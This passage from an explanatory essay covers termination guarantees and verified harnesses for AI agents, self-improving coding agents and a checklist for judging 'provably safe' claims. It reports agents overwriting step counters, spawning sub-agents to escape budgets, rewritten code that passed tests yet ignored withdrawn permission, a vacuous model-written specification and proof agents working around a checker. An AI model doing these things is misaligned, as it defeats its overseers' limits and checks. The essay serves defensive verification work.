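A builder can avoid both problems by limiting the number of pieces. If the agent in the first example never splits a task into more than three pieces, a task of depth d takes at most 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^d steps, which is 121 steps for depth 4. Very weak theories can prove this bound.

### Loops without a ranking function

The proof for the task list works because the harness keeps track of the depth and always lowers it. If the language model assigned the depths instead, it could replace a task with another of the same depth, and the agent might never finish. Many real agent loops likewise have no quantity that must decrease, so no theory contains a proof that they terminate.

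Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 code repositories for agents that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common pattern was a retry without a limit. In one project, the program requests a plan from a model, tries to parse the response, and repeats the request if parsing fails, so it never stops if the model keeps returning malformed plans.

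In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop ended only when the model's output signaled it to stop. Such a loop may end on every run, but its code doesn't guarantee this. Most popular agent frameworks offer a limit on the number of rounds, though Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave it out or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. Their tool missed at least seven cases, so the true total is higher.

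The fix is usually a counter, and a proof about a counter needs very little induction, so Gödel's theorems have little bearing on these problems.

If a loop has a ranking function, a language model can help find it. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), a model proposes candidates and a separate checker tests them. One candidate for a loop with variables x and y was the pair (−y, x − 2). It had the right general form, but its values could fall below 0, so it didn't prove that the loop ends.

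### What a step budget guarantees

The simplest guarantee of termination is a hard limit on the number of steps. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes an agent that revises a draft until further changes in meaning become small. A counter also goes up by 1 in each round, and the loop stops when the counter reaches a fixed maximum, regardless of the other signals. The four-line proof of termination holds even if an adversary writes the drafts, but the paper doesn't prove that the drafts converge.

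Even with such a counter, several things can still go wrong:

- A single round may never end, for example because a tool doesn't respond. Every model call and tool call needs its own time limit.
- The agent may start other agents. If each gets a fresh budget of 100 steps and can start more agents, the total has no limit.
- The counter may go back to 0 when the program restarts, or the agent may be able to overwrite it.
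- The agent may stop at a bad moment, such as after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded it.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution to the second problem. It describes a runtime for self-extending agents in which each agent lends part of its own budget to the agents it starts, so the first agent and all its descendants can never use more in total than the first agent had. The paper proves this with the proof assistant Lean, though so far only for a single batch of loans. Later loans and returned budget would need a further argument.

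The fourth problem is that the budget can make the agent unsafe by stopping it after any step. A builder has to show that stopping is harmless at each of these points, or that something else will clean up. L3M records each action before carrying it out and can repair an agent's conversation after a crash. But if the crash comes after an outside action and before L3M records its result, the agent may not know whether the action took place.

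A budget also can't ensure that the task will get done, because an agent that stops after 1,000 steps without accomplishing anything still meets the guarantee that it will stop.

### How self-improving agents accept changes

The systems now named after the Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving them beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent that learned to work with a different setup, even if the tool seems certain to help.

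The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent analyses the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on 10 programming tasks. If the new version can still edit code, the system tests it on 50 more, and it tests the best versions on another 140.

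After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20.0 per cent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements also helped when the agent ran on language models that the search hadn't used.

A new version can enter the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outscore its parent. In the SWE-bench experiment, the best agent's lineage includes two versions that scored worse than their parents, so requiring a higher score every time would have ended that lineage. This rule is reasonable for a search in a sandbox, but a place in the archive should not count as approval for real use.

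The experiment as a whole was certain to end, whatever code the agents wrote, because the number of rounds was fixed, every run had a time limit, and the agents couldn't change the program that managed the archive.

A fixed benchmark eventually stops being informative. Alex Iacob, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, says an agent can "only get as good as the test that scores it". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system in which the test improves too. The search is divided into periods. During each period, one AI evaluator stays fixed and grades all the agents, while possible replacements compete on examples with known correct answers. A better evaluator can take over only at the end of a period, and the system then deletes every score that depended on the old one.

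The resulting coding agent solved 82.1 per cent of a set of software tasks not used in the search. An agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0 per cent, and the underlying model in a standard harness solved 68.8 per cent.

The results for writing scientific papers are harder to interpret, because other AI systems judged the papers. On average, four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the papers from the fixed-evaluator agent and 40.5 per cent of those from the best new agent, whose search cost about five times as much. At nearly equal cost, the new method reached 38.8 per cent. One of the reviewers came from the new system, but without it the averages would still be about 26 and 44 per cent. A bigger concern is how much the reviewers disagreed, since one accepted 5 per cent of the best agent's papers and another accepted 86 per cent.

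Iacob and colleagues prove that if the estimate of each candidate evaluator's accuracy is off by at most η, the winner is at most 2η less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. With an error of 1 percentage point, for example, a replacement can lose at most 2 points. If the system makes new estimates each time, these losses could add up over many replacements. The theorem also covers only accuracy on the chosen examples, not what the agents do elsewhere, and Moser and colleagues showed that a limited score can keep rising while the true one falls.

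Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a method between a test and a proof. Their system accepts a change only if strong enough statistical evidence shows that it improves a specified score, and it limits the total risk of wrongly accepting a change over the whole series. For example, a builder willing to accept a 5 per cent risk in total could allow 2.5 per cent for the first change, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on, halving the allowance each time. The total risk then stays below 5 per cent however many changes follow. But later changes need stronger and stronger evidence, so the system will miss some real improvements.

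### When the rules change

A program that passes its tests can become unsafe when its environment changes. In an experiment in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, AI editors rewrote programs to run more efficiently. The original program checked before every action whether it still had permission. Some of the rewritten versions reused the result of an earlier check until the user's access token changed, and they passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw permission without changing the token. The versions that reused the earlier result kept acting after permission was withdrawn.

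The researchers gave the systems new tests that exposed the problem. Systems that still chose programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one in 22 of 48 runs, although each of those 22 archives contained a correct program. When the systems scored the programs again, the original set of tests found none of the chosen programs unsafe, but a separate set found 3 of the 48 unsafe.

Another failure came from keeping the current program after rejecting a proposed replacement, even when the current program was itself unsafe. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. A system that kept the current program ran unsafe code in all 14, while one that went back to the original program was safe in all of them. If a new rule makes even the original program unsafe, the system has to pause until it finds a program that passes.

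A proof would not have prevented the first failure. Before the change, someone could have proved that the more efficient program never acts without permission, by assuming as an axiom that permission lasts as long as the token stays the same. That proof would still be valid today, but it would rest on an axiom that is now false.

### Proofs about the layer around the model

Several recent projects put the idea of a fixed filter into practice by verifying the harness, the software between a language model and the outside world. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the most general result. It treats the model as a procedure that may return any action, and proves that the harness blocks every action that breaks the rules. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions, so it remains valid if someone replaces the model with a far more capable one.

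Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small agent framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, can call only tools on an approved list, and can't exceed a set number of steps. As with the fixed filter, the proof is by induction on the number of steps.

The proof assumes that the agent can affect the world only through its approved tools, but a bug in Python or the operating system might give it another way. The guarantee also depends on how narrowly the tools limit the agent's actions. If one of them can run any command, proving that the agent uses only approved tools guarantees very little about what it does.

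L3M is closer to a self-modifying system because its agents write new tools for themselves. Each new tool has to list the permissions it needs, and the harness admits it only if the agent already holds them. When an agent starts another agent, the new one can't receive more authority than its parent had. Eisenach and colleagues prove these rules in Lean, the language the runtime is written in, so a change to the runtime that breaks one of the proofs doesn't compile. This protects a rule only if the same change can't also delete or weaken the theorem that states it.

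The chain of agents in L3M can continue indefinitely, unlike the hierarchy of theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built, because a child may have as much authority as its parent. The parent also doesn't have to trust its child's proofs, because the harness checks both of them by the same rules. L3M therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle, but only for limits on authority, so an agent and its children can still use their permissions badly.

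Other projects verify the policy that decides on each tool call. *Agenra* (2026) proves in Lean that its core handles permissions correctly, for example that it uses up a one-time permit before sending the action. *VeriGuard* (2025) turns a plain-language request into policy code and formal constraints, and a verifier proves that the code meets the constraints. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates written instructions into access rules in the Cedar language, and a separate program enforces the rules.

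*NOMOS* (2026) also compiles written policies into checks. Its gate sensibly uses only facts from real tool results or the user, never the model's own claims. If a refund requires a receipt, for example, the model can't get the refund approved by saying it has seen the receipt.

Some systems combine proofs with unproved judgements. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to check the structure of an agent's workflow, but it relies partly on a language model to decide whether each step of an actual run met its conditions. A user who reads only that the workflow is "verified in Lean" could easily assume that the language model's decisions are proved too.

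| Work | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | File reads, approved tools and the number of steps, for any model output | Effects that bypass the harness, and whether the rules are the right ones |
| Eisenach and colleagues | File paths, authority, budgets and the permissions of new tools | Whether anyone can forge a permission, and links that lead out of a permitted folder, which the program checks as it runs |
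| *Agenra* | How the core grants and uses permissions | Wrong descriptions of tools, hidden effects and the judgements of its content scanners |
| *VeriGuard* | That the policy code meets its formal constraints | Whether the constraints express what the user asked for |

### The case for and against guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues called this approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this work as a priority, along with building large systems from small verified parts.

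The best argument for using proofs is that tests and training can't rule out rare failures, particularly in a system that might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A proof covers every case in the model, including cases nobody thought of. People who don't trust one another can also rely on the same guarantee, since anyone can run the checker.

But the specification may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of specifying and enforcing safety for agents. When language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning, so a verifier using them would check the wrong claim most of the time.

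Moon and Varshney had a language model write the formal description of an agent whose important actions didn't match any field in their template. When the model could see the agent's code, it left the field empty. The rule applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was true whatever the agent did. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three other checks designed to catch bad specifications.

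A correct specification can also fail to make the agent useful. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, but the result is still a good reason to state rules for whole tasks as well as for single actions.

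Modeling the world accurately is a bigger difficulty. Suppose someone proves that an AI system running a chemical plant never lets the pressure in a tank exceed a limit. The proof needs equations for how the pressure responds when the system opens a valve. If the equations leave out the possibility that a valve sticks, the proof remains valid but the tank may still burst. Engineers know a lot about valves, but nobody has comparable equations for how people will respond to a persuasive message.

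The neural network itself usually remains unverified. Containment proofs hold whatever the network outputs, so they can't show that an output is true or helpful. An agent with permission to email a customer can still send the customer a lie. The Singapore Consensus mentions another approach, which is to turn some of what a network has learned into ordinary verified code. It compares this to a physicist, who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one their brain uses to recognise their mother. Abilities like recognising a person may be hard to verify this way.

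Compared with these problems, independence from PA is a minor obstacle for the systems in the table. Their guarantees need induction on the number of steps or on the family of agents, which is well within PA. The failures researchers report come from missing limits, outdated tests and incorrect specifications. Independence would matter more if a harness let agents act because *their own* theory had proved an action safe, or let them raise their own limits whenever they could prove that the process would still end.

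I think the case for guaranteed safe AI is strong when the rule concerns something the harness completely controls, such as files, permissions or spending. The case gets weaker as the rule depends on more facts about the outside world. A proof that depends on such facts can still be useful because it requires people to state their assumptions, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that those assumptions are well supported.

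### Proofs written by AI

In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean that run to millions of lines. This makes one of the main arguments against verifying software much weaker. Until recently, writing the proofs took too much work.

AI agents also write proofs about ordinary programs. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that prove parts of a widely used compression library free of memory errors. One agent divides the work among others, because each can handle only a few hundred proof steps before handing over to a new one. When the proof checker timed out, agents sometimes assumed the tool was broken and tried to work around it, so the researchers added a reminder that the proof was at fault.

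Such proofs can be trustworthy even if the agents that write them aren't. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent can retry within a fixed budget, but only the proof assistant's small kernel determines whether a proof is correct. The agents working on the compression library also can't change the statement they have to prove or add new axioms. Without these restrictions, an agent could prove an easier statement or assume whatever it needed.

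People have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but they don't have to read a million lines of proof. As proofs become easier to produce, checking the theorem and definitions becomes a larger share of the work. AI can help with that too, for instance by looking for harmful programs that satisfy the definition of "safe".

Better proof search doesn't change which axioms a proof needs. No amount of computing power will let an AI system find a proof of Goodstein's theorem that a gate limited to PA would accept. AI can still reduce the uncertainty when no proof turns up. If a very capable prover finds a proof in Lean but none in PA, the builder has good reason to look for an independence argument like the one for Goodstein's theorem.

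### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

Anyone who hears that an AI agent is "provably safe" or "guaranteed to stop" can ask the following:

1. **Is there a proof?** In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, for example, a "certificate" means that a program passed a set of tests.
2. **Which program is it about?** It may cover the harness, the policy code or the neural network. If the agent can rewrite that program, find out whether the proof covers the later versions too.
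3. **What does the theorem state?** Read the formal statement and its definitions, and try them on a program that is obviously harmful. If the harmful program passes, the theorem is too weak.
4. **What could bypass the verified part?** Look for tools that can run any command, direct network access, and any step where an unverified model makes the decision.
5. **What does the proof assume about the world?** Ask who checks those assumptions, how often, and what the system does when one of them turns out to be false.
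6. **If the claim is that the agent stops, what goes down at every step?** Ordinary code should compute this quantity, not the model. If its values are ordinals, ask for a separate bound on the running time.
7. **If there is a budget, what does it include?** It should cover slow tools, restarts and any other agents that the agent starts. Stopping halfway should also be safe.
8. **Which theory checks the proof, and has anyone added axioms?** If the argument relies on a theory's own proofs being right, the guarantee needs a stronger theory or an explicit assumption.
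9. **What runs when the gate says no?** If the answer is "the current program", someone has to show that the current program is still safe.
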